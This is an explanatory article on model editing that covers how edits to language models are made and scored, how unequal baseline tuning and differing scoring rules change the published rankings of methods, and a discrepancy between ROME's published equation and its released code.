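# Reproducibility and fair baselines in comparisons of model-editing and safety methods

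## Model editing and what a fair comparison requires

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, is the practice of changing a few chosen facts or behaviours of a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model as it was. A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The weights stay fixed after training, so errors and outdated facts remain. Retraining the whole model for each correction would be far too expensive, so editing methods make a small, targeted change instead.

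Many model-editing methods now compete, and researchers who introduce a new one usually publish a table in which it beats its predecessors. Researchers do the same for unlearning (removing the influence of chosen training data, or a body of knowledge), steering (adding a direction to the model's internal activity while it runs) and tamper-resistant training (making safeguards hard to strip out by further training). How useful such a table is depends on its results for the older methods, the baselines. The inventor of the new method has usually coded these baselines, chosen their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the layer to edit), picked the starting model and scored the results.

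### One edit from request to test

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, giving (s, r, o*). *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives an example from CounterFact, one of the field's two standard datasets. The requested edit changes the answer to the prompt "Leonardo Balada found employment in" from "Pittsburgh" to "Paris".

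A method such as ROME then picks a layer and calculates what it would have to output when processing "Leonardo Balada" for the model to answer "Paris". It adds a correction to the layer's weight matrix so that the layer produces roughly this output, and leaves the model's other weights unchanged.

The experimenter then tests the edited model with three kinds of prompt. The original prompt should give "Paris". So should a rephrasing, which in CounterFact opens with an irrelevant sentence about an army camp near Asahan and then continues "Leonardo Balada worked in". But "Carlo Rovelli was employed in", which is about a different person, should still give "Pittsburgh". An edit that turns every "Pittsburgh" into "Paris" would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

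These checks correspond to the three standard measures. Write f₀ for the original model, f for the edited one, x for the edited prompt and a for the new answer. Each measure is the share of cases in which a condition holds:

- reliability (or efficacy): f(x) = a
- generalization: f(x′) = a, where x′ is a rephrasing of x
- locality (or specificity): f(u) = f₀(u), where u is an unrelated prompt

The other standard dataset, ZsRE, consists of questions. In one entry, the main question is what company built the USS Leedstown (Bethlehem Steel), the rephrasing replaces "built" with "manufactures", and the unrelated question is about the age of a soap-opera actress. ZsRE was created for extracting relations from text, and it proved too easy for editing because unedited models often already give the right answers high scores. The ROME paper therefore introduced CounterFact, which uses false statements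 that no model would have learned in training. Each dataset has around 20,000 entries and came with its own rule for deciding when an answer counts, and the choice of rule affects the ranking more than one would expect.

In the simplest protocol, the experimenter makes one edit, tests the model, and restores the original weights before the next edit. Batch editing makes many edits at once. Sequential editing makes them one after another, or in successive batches, on the same model, and damage accumulates. Li and colleagues found that most methods preserved the general abilities of Llama-2-7B for fewer than 20 edits. After 10,000 sequential edits with methods such as ROME, the models they tested returned an empty string or random characters for every input.

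### The families of methods

Fine-tuning is the obvious approach. It continues ordinary training on only the new facts. The experimenter may adjust all the weights, one layer, or a small add-on. LoRA, the most common add-on, freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to them. Fine-tuning is also the baseline that editing papers most often beat, in good part because of how the researchers set it up.

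Locate-then-edit methods identify the layers thought to store a fact and directly compute the change to their weights. ROME makes a rank-one change (a column of numbers multiplied by a row) to edit a single fact. MEMIT extends the calculation to many facts at once, and AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave existing knowledge unchanged.

A trained editor network is a second, smaller network that converts a fine-tuning step into a better weight update. For one layer and one edit, the fine-tuning gradient factors into a product δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ is the error signal at its output. MEND, an early example, trains a network to map the pair (δ, u) to a new pair, whose product becomes the weight change. The network is trained on practice edits, with one loss term that rewards the new answer on rephrased prompts and another that penalises any change in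 the model's answers to unrelated prompts. Two successors, MALMEN and RLEdit, are designed for large batches of edits and long sequences of edits, respectively.

Added-memory methods store new facts separately from the original weights and use a selection mechanism to determine whether each query needs them. SERAC uses a classifier for this, GRACE uses a table of stored codes, and WISE uses a side memory with a router.

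Finally, one can put the facts in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. This works well with few edits, but many edits may not fit in the prompt. When Pohl and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ZsRE fell from 0.771 with 64 facts in the prompt to 0.549 with 512, because they cut off whatever did not fit. Retrieving only the four facts closest to each query avoided the drop.

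### Where a baseline's number comes from

An author who needs a figure for an older method has four ways to get one.

The easiest way to get a baseline figure is to copy it from an earlier paper, but that paper may have measured it under different conditions from the new experiment, even when the metric and dataset have the same names. *EMSEdit* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a trained editor network, reports a locality of 42% on ZsRE with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. *ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026), which introduces a gated memory inside one layer, reports at least 98% on the same dataset with a closely related model. *EMSEdit* counts an answer to an unrelated question only if it is correct, while *ALOE* counts it if it matches the unedited model's answer, right or wrong. The two papers also differ in the number of edits, so neither figure can be used as a baseline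 in the other paper's comparison.

Rerunning a method with its original code gives results under the new conditions, but the published settings were still chosen for the old ones. In the ALOE experiments, for example, MEMIT was run with published settings on a stream of 839 CounterFact edits. Its reliability was 0.056 on Llama-2-7B and 0.859 on Qwen3-8B. We can't tell from these two numbers whether MEMIT is weak on Llama-2 or the settings were poorly suited to the task. A rerun also repeats any mistakes in the original code.

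When researchers re-implement someone else's method, mistakes in their code may count against the method. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, a paper on unlearning in image classifiers, compared their method with nine baselines. DELETE had no official code, so they re-implemented it from its description, and it came last on their overall score for ImageNet. Two baselines with a similar profile scored nearly as low, which suggests that DELETE's low score reflects the method itself, but a reader cannot rule out errors in the re-implementation.

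The last option is to test the weights that the older method's developers released. This guarantees that the method ran as they intended. But the results also depend on their base model, their data and when they stopped training, so the test compares two trained models and provides much less evidence about the two methods.

### What can be equal, and why it cannot all be equal at once

Five things can differ between the two sides of a comparison: the information and data each method receives, the quality of its code, its tuning budget (how many settings the experimenter tried and what data they used to choose the best one), the model it starts from, and the scoring.

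Information is easy to overlook. To build its memory, ALOE takes paraphrases of each request along with prompts about the same subject that should not trigger the edit. ROME sees no paraphrases. Trained editor networks need a stock of practice edits, and their scores depend on how much of it they get: MALMEN's performance dropped sharply when Li and colleagues allowed it a single training step. Extra information is no offence if people who use the method would have it too. But then part of any lead belongs to the data. (In ALOE's case the paraphrases bought less than one might think, since its generalization, between 0.217 and 0.472, stayed below that of the best baseline on each model.)

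An experimenter cannot equalise all five conditions, because some of them conflict. The clearest conflict is between identical settings and equal tuning. Lee and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each method and settled on values from 0.000005 for two of their baselines to 0.001 for another, a factor of 200. Using the same value for every method would have looked fair, but it would have suited only a few of them and worked very badly for the rest.

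Giving every method the same number of attempts can also be unfair. Li and colleagues report that AlphaEdit takes about 27.8 times as long as RLEdit in sequential editing, so twenty attempts each would give AlphaEdit far more computing time, while equal time would leave it with one attempt or none. A method with six sensitive settings also needs more attempts than a method with one. Giving every method the same information is also a problem, because withholding practice edits from a trained editor leaves no method to test.

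Settings tuned for one job may also not suit another. Pohl and colleagues tuned LoRA for batches of 16 edits and used MEMIT's published settings, which were available for only two models. On ZsRE with GPT-J, LoRA led MEMIT by 0.756 to 0.727 at 16 edits but trailed it by 0.686 to 0.735 at 2,048. The reversal was sharper with the smaller GPT2-XL, where LoRA fell from 0.595 at 16 edits to 0.037 at 64 while MEMIT rose slightly. Pohl and colleagues attribute this to their LoRA settings for that model, which they describe as not optimal at other batch sizes. Someone who saw only the 64-edit results would conclude that LoRA cannot edit GPT2-XL.

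### Three conventions for tuning

Recent authors handle the problem in at least three ways, and each can defend the choice as fair.

For ALOE, Li and colleagues ran the baselines at their published configurations in the shared library EasyEdit, wherever the library supported them. This protects them from accusations of sabotaging the baselines, but the published values suit the models and edit counts they were chosen for, as the MEMIT figures above show. The 2024 study by Li and colleagues warned that results depend heavily on each method's settings, and tested each method only on models it supports. That limit is sensible, but a method can support a model even if nobody has tuned it for a thousand edits in a row.

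The EMSEdit paper keeps the settings of the trained editors "largely consistent" in order "to ensure a fair comparison", with the same network size, learning rates and layers to edit. Some values differ because the methods differ by design. EMSEdit takes two gradient steps per edit while the others take one, and the weight on its penalty for large changes is 0.5, compared with 0.0001 for RLEdit.

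The number of steps strongly affects the results. With 8,192 edits at once on Llama-3, EMSEdit's reliability was 70% with one step and 86% with two. In sequential editing it was 89% with one, 96% with two and 55% with four. Li and colleagues could therefore choose EMSEdit's step count on the benchmark itself, while the competing methods in the main table stayed at one step. They then also tested MALMEN and RLEdit with a second step. MALMEN's average score rose by about 10% and RLEdit's by about 7%, and the paper describes both as comparable to EMSEdit. This experiment is the most informative in the paper because it traces most of EMSEdit's lead to the second step, which the older methods can also use.

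Identical values can also produce a broken baseline. In the same paper, 18,000 sequential ZsRE edits with MEND destroyed GPT-J: the edited model gave the new answer in 0.6% of cases and answered 0.5% of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 51% and 29% after plain fine-tuning. This might happen at any setting, since MEND was not designed for such long sequences, but testing one setting cannot show whether it would.

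In *Erase at the Core*, Lee and colleagues come closest to equal tuning. They started every method from the same trained model, searched over settings for each baseline, and kept the settings with the best overall score. However, they mention "multiple runs" without saying how many settings they tried for each method. They also chose settings using the same score they report, so the selection and the final evaluation share data.

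That score is a harmonic mean of nine quantities, so one low component pulls down the whole score. One component rewards dissimilarity between the unlearned model's internal features and the original's. Yet the ideal result of unlearning, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, is quite similar to the original, at 86 on a scale where 100 is identical. Under the full formula, the retrained model scores about 57, below four of the ten methods meant to imitate it. Tuning a baseline to maximise this score may therefore move it away from the goal it was designed for, however many settings the search covers.

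### The best of twenty settings

Unequal tuning can create a lead even when two editing methods are equally good. Suppose each method's scores across settings follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 points. The experimenter runs the baseline once, but tries 20 settings for the new method and reports the best score.

If F(v) is the probability that one run scores v or less, then F(v)ⁿ is the probability that the best of n independent runs scores v or less. The average best score can be computed from this distribution. For 20 draws from a normal distribution, it is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the new method is therefore expected to lead an equally good method by about 3.7 points.

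| Settings tried for the new method | Expected lead over one run of an equal baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

The new method will also nearly always win. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the single baseline run wins only one time in 21. The first few extra settings make the most difference, so even a small tuning budget helps. Trying five settings for the baseline would cut the expected lead from 3.7 points to 1.4.

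Two points is a reasonable assumption. Lee and colleagues report their method's overall score at seven settings, and the standard deviation is about 2.3 points. They adopted the best of the seven, which scores 3.5 points above the average. Their lead over the strongest baseline is 15 points, far more than this choice could explain. EMSEdit varies much more, between 96% and 55% as the number of steps changes.

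How to interpret the 3.7-point lead depends on why the scores vary. The variation may be noise, caused by the seed that fixes the random choices in a run or by which test questions happened to be chosen. In that case, the winning setting is no better than the other 19, and if it were run again with new seeds on fresh data, its expected score would fall back to the average.

The variation may also be real, because some learning rates suit the method better than others. In that case, the method's lead at its best setting will replicate on fresh data. But the lead doesn't show which method is better, because the baseline has good settings too and nobody looked for them. Only tuning the baseline exposes this problem, since the usual safeguards, held-out data and repeated seeds, test only whether the lead replicates.

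Most experiments will contain some of each. If half of the variance is noise, about half of the lead, 1.9 points, remains on fresh data, and that half comes from neglecting the baseline.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, argued that papers should report results against the tuning budget. In 2018, Lucic and colleagues and, separately, Henderson and colleagues had advocated estimating the average and spread of the best score by repeatedly resampling the recorded runs. Dodge and colleagues replaced the resampling with a direct formula. They regard a comparison as reproducible if two groups with different implementations would reach the same conclusion about which method is better, and they show that this conclusion can depend on how long each group searches. In one experiment, they tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and a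 convolutional neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 attempts, but the network overtook it with more. They therefore propose that papers include a curve showing the expected best score after each number of attempts, from one up to the total made. The curve needs no extra runs because the search has already produced the scores. The calculation above gives the curve when F is replaced with the observed share of runs that scored v or less.

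Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, objected to that last step. The formula in effect draws scores with replacement, so the same run can turn up twice, and the estimate of the best score is too low on average. In one simulation, based on 25 recorded runs, this error reversed the order of two models at budgets of 20 and above. Tang and colleagues prefer to average the best score over every possible subset of n recorded runs, which removes the bias. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, apparently because their estimates vary less. The two groups disagree about how to draw the curve, but both want authors to state the budget. None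 of the papers on ALOE, EMSEdit and Erase at the Core includes such a curve for its baselines.

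## How the scoring rule changes the ranking

ZsRE and CounterFact each came with a rule for deciding whether an edited model gave the right answer, and more recent datasets use a third. These rules can give different results for the same edited model. If a stricter rule lowers every method's score by about the same amount, editing works less well than people thought, but the ranking stays the same. A claim that one method beats another is wrong only if the stricter rule changes their order.

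### Three rules applied to one edit

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from "Illinois Institute of Technology" to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. For simplicity, we treat each word here as one token.

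The ZsRE rule scores an answer token by token without having the model generate it. The experimenter appends the correct answer to the prompt and runs the whole text through the model once. For an answer with tokens a₁ … aₘ, the score is the share of positions j at which aⱼ is the model's most probable token after the prompt and a₁ … aⱼ₋₁. Supplying the correct preceding tokens is called teacher forcing. It is useful in training because it keeps an early mistake from spoiling later predictions. It has the same effect in a test, where it gives the model help that no real user could provide.

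The CounterFact rule compares two answers. The experimenter computes the probability of the old answer and of the new one, each as the product of its tokens' probabilities, again with the correct preceding words supplied. The edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable. (Some versions average over the tokens instead, which removes the advantage that a product gives to short answers.)

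MQuAKE and RippleEdits, two newer datasets that also test whether a model can draw inferences from an edited fact, use string matching. The model writes a fixed number of tokens, and the experimenter searches the text for the new answer or one of its listed aliases.

Suppose that the model, once given "Massachusetts", always continues with "Institute of Technology". The three rules would then score four possible outputs as follows.

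| What the edited model would write | Word by word | Likelier of two | String match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Illinois Institute of Technology" | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| "Carnegie Mellon University", while rating Massachusetts above Illinois | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| "Illinois Institute of Technology, after a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology" | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

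Under word-by-word scoring, a completely failed edit still scores 0.75, because the experimenter supplies the one word that distinguishes the two institutes. An edit can count as successful under the two-answer rule even if the model would write neither answer, and under string matching if the model only mentions the new answer in passing.

### The fall from 96.8% to 38.5%

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the older scoring overstates what edits achieve. They built QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions from three widely used collections: Natural Questions (which people had typed into Google), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and its answer is "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 rephrased the questions and identified the subject of each, which locate-then-edit methods need. The researchers tested each model only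 on questions it had answered wrongly before editing, so each edit addressed a real error.

Their test procedure, WILD, differs from the older one in four ways:

- The prompt opens with a short instruction to answer the question. Older tests reuse the exact prompt from the edit.
- The model writes freely, without teacher forcing.
- It continues until it produces a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break. Older tests cut the output at the length of the correct answer.
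- A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges the whole answer right or wrong. Older tests give partial credit for each matching token.

(The paper on LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method covered in the next section but one, also uses WILD.)

Six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat under WILD, compared with 96.8% under the older procedure. The individual scores reported by Yang and colleagues show that both averages come from the same kind of edit on the same questions.

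| Method | Older procedure | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning on the words of the new answer) | 1.000 | 0.611 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 |

The ranking changes a great deal under WILD. WISE (2024) leads ROME (2022) by four points under the older procedure but trails it by 37 points under WILD. MEMIT rises from last to third. On Llama-3-8b, FT-M also loses first place, with its score falling from 1.000 to 0.560 while ROME's falls from 0.987 to 0.691.

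Most of the drop in reliability comes from the scoring rather than from harder questions in QAEdit, since the older datasets show nearly the same drop. Averaged over the methods and three models, reliability falls from 0.956 to 0.438 on ZsRE, from 0.965 to 0.557 on CounterFact and from 0.956 to 0.389 on QAEdit.

### Separating the causes

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the procedure at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their separate experiments form a sequence, and each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

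| Change | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older procedure | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.908 | 0.998 |
| Add the instruction | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.838 | 0.412 |
| Let the model write freely | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.036 |
| Replace partial credit with the judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.482 | 0.003 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.108 | 0.000 |

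The first two changes account for nearly all the reordering. Adding the instruction moves GRACE from second place to last, apparently because a question preceded by an instruction often fails to match its entry in GRACE's table of codes. Free generation then moves ROME ahead of FT-M. Replacing partial credit doesn't change the order. It lowers every method's score by five to eleven points except GRACE's, which is already almost zero. Letting the model end its own answers lowers WISE's score far more than those of the top three methods, but the only change in order is that MEMIT moves 0.001 ahead of FT-M.

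Yang and colleagues call teacher forcing the most severe problem because it reveals both the content and the length of the answer. Their experiments suggest that the length often matters more. Without the instruction, letting the model write freely but keeping the length cut-off lowers the five methods' average score only from 0.97 to 0.93. Removing the cut-off then lowers the average judged score from 0.91 to 0.30. With the instruction, the two changes lower the average by similar amounts, 0.19 and 0.20.

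The cut-off matters so much because edited models often give the right answer and then keep generating text. Asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, one model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both count as wrong because the judge is instructed to reject repeated answers and statements that contradict the correct one. That is reasonable if the aim is a usable model, but it means the 38.5% reflects both edits that failed to produce the right answer and edits that produced it but left the model unable to stop.

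Choices within WILD also affect the ranking. When the model writes freely and decides when to stop, GRACE scores 0.301 and FT-M 0.202 without the instruction. Adding the instruction changes the scores to zero for GRACE and 0.528 for FT-M. This comparison depends on one line of the prompt, although a method that answers only the exact edited prompt deserves a low rank for most purposes.

The last experiment applied 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence to the same model. Under WILD, average reliability across all methods and models fell to about 9%. FT-M averaged 40.5% and the rest about 3%. (Yang and colleagues report 9.3% for the methods other than FT-M in their text, but the results in their table average 9.3% only with FT-M included.) The stricter scoring hardly affects the ranking here. On all three models, FT-M comes first, WISE second and GRACE third under both procedures, and the methods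 below them are close to zero under WILD.

Although FT-M leads, it damaged nearly all the unrelated answers, with a locality under WILD of 0.072 on Llama-2-7b-chat and 0.004 on Llama-3-8b. GRACE kept a perfect locality of 1.000 but learned almost nothing. The number of edits per batch also matters. On Llama-3-8b, MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, and FT-M did best with one edit at a time.

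### MEMIT first or last on the same dataset

Pohl and colleagues applied all three older rules to the same edited models. They compared MEMIT, LoRA, and their own two ways of putting facts in the prompt (either all that fit or only the four closest to the query), with 16 edits per batch. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the results depended a lot on the rule.

| Method | Word by word | Likelier of two | String match |
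|---|---|---|---|
| All facts in the prompt | 0.391 | 0.794 | 0.511 |
| Four retrieved facts | 0.365 | 0.800 | 0.505 |
| LoRA | 0.356 | 0.688 | 0.442 |
| MEMIT | 0.312 | 0.866 | 0.462 |
| Unedited model | 0.095 | 0.614 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first when the experimenter compares two answers, third (ahead of LoRA) under string matching, and last under word-by-word scoring. Pohl and colleagues write that MEMIT does worst under both of the latter rules, but their figures contradict this for string matching. MEMIT ranks the same under all three rules on the smaller GPT2-XL. Comparing two answers is CounterFact's standard rule, so a paper that followed the usual practice would have reported MEMIT as the best of the four methods.

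On RippleEdits with GPT-J, the unedited model scores highest under string matching, at 0.543, followed by LoRA at 0.537, and MEMIT comes last at 0.475. Under word-by-word scoring, the unedited model comes last, at 0.353. It probably does well under string matching because RippleEdits includes questions about facts that should survive the edit, which by design the unedited model answers perfectly. Reporting only the editing methods' scores would hide the fact that the unedited model beats them all under string matching.

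On ZsRE, by contrast, requiring the model to write the answer mostly lowers the scores without changing the ranking. Putting all the facts in the prompt ranks first and LoRA second under both rules that apply there, while MEMIT and retrieval swap the last two places. The unedited GPT-J scores 0.278 word by word and 0.066 when it has to write the answer, so it gets about a quarter of the maximum word-by-word score without any edit.

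String matching also requires choosing how many tokens the model writes. To test the effect of longer outputs, Pohl and colleagues had people read the answers to 200 prompts and judge whether the first answer in each was correct. Some matches were accidental. The edited answer to "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" was Rome. One model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament and, three sentences later, that he was born in Rome, which the program counted as a success. In another case, a model correctly named lithium as the main mineral in lithium batteries, but the program missed that answer because it began with a capital letter and found a match only later, in "lithium salts".

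With 24 tokens of output, string matching agreed with the human raters in 88% to 92% of cases across datasets. The error rate over whole datasets is probably lower, because three quarters of the sample came from prompts where at least one method matched only late in a longer output. False matches become more common beyond about 30 tokens and affect some methods more than others. As outputs grew longer, retrieval narrowed its gap with the method that puts all facts in the prompt, and the hand check suggests that much of this gain came from false matches.

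Using a language model as the judge may avoid this problem, but only if the model is good enough. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the raters in 90% to 96% of cases, slightly more often than string matching did, while the smaller Mistral-7B agreed in only 63% to 76%.

### Scoring what should stay the same

Locality scores have a similar problem. They are usually calculated by comparing an edited model's answers with the dataset's reference answers, which can mislead if the model didn't give those answers before editing. In the 2026 study, Liu and colleagues put 2,000 unrelated ZsRE questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a judge model rated only 33% of its answers as agreeing with the dataset's. Word-by-word scoring gave nearly the same result on questions where the model agreed with the dataset (40.6%) as on those where it did not (37.6%).

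One proposed score compares the model before and after the edit. It lists the k most likely next tokens after an unrelated prompt for each version and measures the share of tokens that appear on both lists. With k = 1, this checks whether the model would still begin its answer with the same token.

To test whether each measure detects damage, they used a setting in MEMIT that controls how strongly the method protects other knowledge. MEMIT chooses the weight change Δ that minimises

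Σ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λΣ‖Δkⱼ‖²

W is the layer's weight matrix, kᵢ is the layer's input for an edited fact, and mᵢ is the output that would produce the new answer. The inputs kⱼ come from unrelated text, so the second sum measures how much the edit changes the layer's output on that text, and a smaller λ protects that output less.

Liu and colleagues reduced λ by a factor of 10,000. On CounterFact, the two-answer locality score fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while first-token agreement fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. On ZsRE, the word-by-word score rose from 39.4% to 42.9%, while first-token agreement fell from 82.6% to 29.4%. Every edited version also had a higher word-by-word score than the unedited model's 38.5%, which makes little sense for a measure of preservation.

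Ten methods were then ranked on both datasets, using 2,000 edits in a single batch. On ZsRE with Llama-3, AdaEdit and PMET, two locate-then-edit methods, rank highest on word-by-word locality but eighth and ninth on first-token agreement, at about 13%. AlphaEdit leads MEMIT by 45.3% to 43.3% on word-by-word locality and trails it by 32.6% to 46.0% on first-token agreement. WISE moves from ninth to first, but largely because it changed the model so little. It gave the new answer 40.6% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the unedited model.

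The older rankings also differ between the two datasets. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Between ZsRE and CounterFact, the average τ was 0.10 for the older locality measures and 0.82 for the new ones. The same contrast appears with GPT2-XL and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The choice of locality measure changes the ranking of methods, but the new measures have limitations. The λ experiment partly favours them by construction, since λ limits changes in the model's internal activity and the new measures count any change. They are also based only on the next token after the prompt, so a model that used to begin with "The actor was" and now begins with the actor's name would count as changed, even if it gives the same answer. Some of the measured damage on ZsRE may be harmless changes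 of this kind. The share of answers that exactly match the reference text rose from 0.2% before editing to 5.1% after MEMIT and 10.0% after AdaEdit, which would fit a shift towards shorter answers.

### Negated prompts and fact-checking

Standard tests measure how often the model gives the new answer when prompted for it. They rarely include prompts for which the new answer would be wrong, except prompts about other subjects. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, added such prompts. After an edit that changed Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English, the model still tended to answer "English" when given the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

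Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods on four datasets, with 2,000 edits in batches of 100, and required an exact match. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the new answer appeared for 98.2% of the ordinary CounterFact prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. On ZsRE the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. They argue that the edits tie a name to an answer regardless of the words between them. As evidence, they report that models edited with negated sentences, such as "is not English", also usually answered "English" to the ordinary prompt.

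The paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset is too strong, though. On WikiCounterfact, another of the four datasets, MEMIT gave the new answer to 77.5% of ordinary prompts but only 6.2% of negated ones, and the other eight methods behaved similarly on Llama-3. The paper also doesn't report negation results for the unedited model. Language models may handle "is not" badly even before editing, so it is hard to say how much of the failure comes from editing.

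On CounterFact with Llama-3, all nine methods gave the new answer to between 67% and 77% of negated prompts. This is a problem for locate-then-edit methods as a family, but it gives little reason to prefer one over another.

A second test, in which the edited model judged whether the new fact was true or false, did change the ranking. On CounterFact with Llama-3, AlphaEdit had the lowest exact-match reliability of the nine methods, at 95.6%, but the highest fact-checking accuracy, at 76.5%. EMMET scored 97.0% on reliability and 46.1% on fact-checking. AlphaEdit also ranked first in fact-checking on ZsRE and WikiCounterfact with Llama-3, but with Qwen2.5 it did not rank first on any of the four datasets. AlphaEdit's scores also differ between papers.

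It is too early to rank AlphaEdit first on this basis. The edited model should call every statement in the fact-checking test true, so a model that answered "true" to everything would score perfectly. That may explain why EMMET scored 74.1% on fact-checking for MQuAKE with Qwen2.5, when no other method exceeded 17% and EMMET had given the new answer to only 38.2% of the ordinary prompts. The test should also include statements that the edited model should call false.

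### What the older rules are good for

One reason to keep the older rules is that they require less computation. Word-by-word scoring takes one pass through the model and the two-answer rule takes two, while generating 20 tokens takes 20 steps and using a judge means running another model. The older scores also stay the same if another laboratory repeats the calculation, while a judge's verdicts depend on its version and instructions.

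The two-answer rule can also test more narrowly whether an edit had an effect. A researcher studying where a model stores facts may not care whether the model stops generating text afterwards. The rule can detect that a weight change made the new answer more likely even if another answer is still the most likely, which string matching would miss.

Yang and colleagues' experiments support this defence for the exact prompt used in the edit. They had Llama-3 generate text without an instruction and without being fed the correct words, then cut its output at the answer's length. The judge accepted 100% of FT-M's answers, 99% of GRACE's, 95% of ROME's, 89% of MEMIT's and 70% of WISE's. Most of the edits had therefore worked on that prompt.

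But success on this narrower question does little to help rank the methods. GRACE's score fell from 99% to 0.3% when the prompt included an instruction. Under the full older procedure, with teacher forcing and partial credit, all six methods on Llama-2 scored between 0.929 and 1.000, so none could lead by much.

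## ROME: published code that differed from the published equation

A baseline can also lose a comparison because of a mistake in its authors' code. This happened with ROME, one of the most widely used editing methods. The mistake went unnoticed for two years because it barely affects results on the usual single-edit test.

### The update in the paper

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME to test an idea about where a language model stores facts. Each block of the model contains a small two-layer network. The paper's experiments suggested that, in the middle blocks, this network retrieves facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

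They treat the second layer's weight matrix W as a lookup table. The vector that enters it is a key k, which identifies the subject, and the vector that leaves it is a value Wk, which carries what the model knows about the subject. ROME changes W so that the subject's key retrieves a new value, in three steps:

1. It finds the key by running text that ends with the subject through the model and recording the vector that enters W at the subject's last token. This vector depends on the words before the subject, so ROME puts various random snippets of text in front and averages the resulting keys. We write k̄ for this averaged key.
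2. It searches for a value v that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "[subject] is a", so that a video game, for example, remains a video game.
3. It computes the new matrix that returns v for k̄ and otherwise disturbs the table as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be the keys of existing facts and the columns of V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues assume that the original W minimises ‖WK − V‖, which implies WC = VKᵀ. If the new matrix Ŵ minimises the same error under the extra condition Ŵk̄ = v, then ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk̄ᵀ for some vector Λ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives Ŵ − W = Λuᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k̄. The extra condition then determines Λ, and the result is

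Ŵ = W + (v − Wk̄)uᵀ / (uᵀk̄)

This rank-one change shifts the layer's output in the same direction for every input k, by an amount proportional to uᵀk. Dividing by uᵀk̄ makes the shift exactly the right size for k̄.

### The update in the code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code computes something slightly different:

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk₀)uᵀ / (uᵀk₀), where u is still C⁻¹k̄

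Here k₀ is the key for the prompt with no random text in front. The code therefore uses the averaged key to compute u, but uses k₀ to compute the layer's current output and the denominator.

The discrepancy is easy to miss because the edit still works. The code's version returns exactly v for k₀, and the standard reliability test uses the bare prompt. The two keys are also similar for most subjects, so the edit changes the output by about the right amount for other prompts too.

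With a single key k throughout, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive. The code's denominator combines two keys, so it can be close to zero when they are very different, even if neither is small.

For example, suppose keys have two components, the layer's output is a single number, and C is the identity matrix, so u = k̄. The averaged key is (3, 0), and the edit has to raise the output by 6.

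| Version | Bare key k₀ | Denominator | Change to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's equation | not used | 9 | (2, 0) |
| Code, similar keys | (2.8, 0.5) | 8.4 | (2.14, 0) |
| Code, dissimilar keys | (0.01, 3) | 0.03 | (600, 0) |

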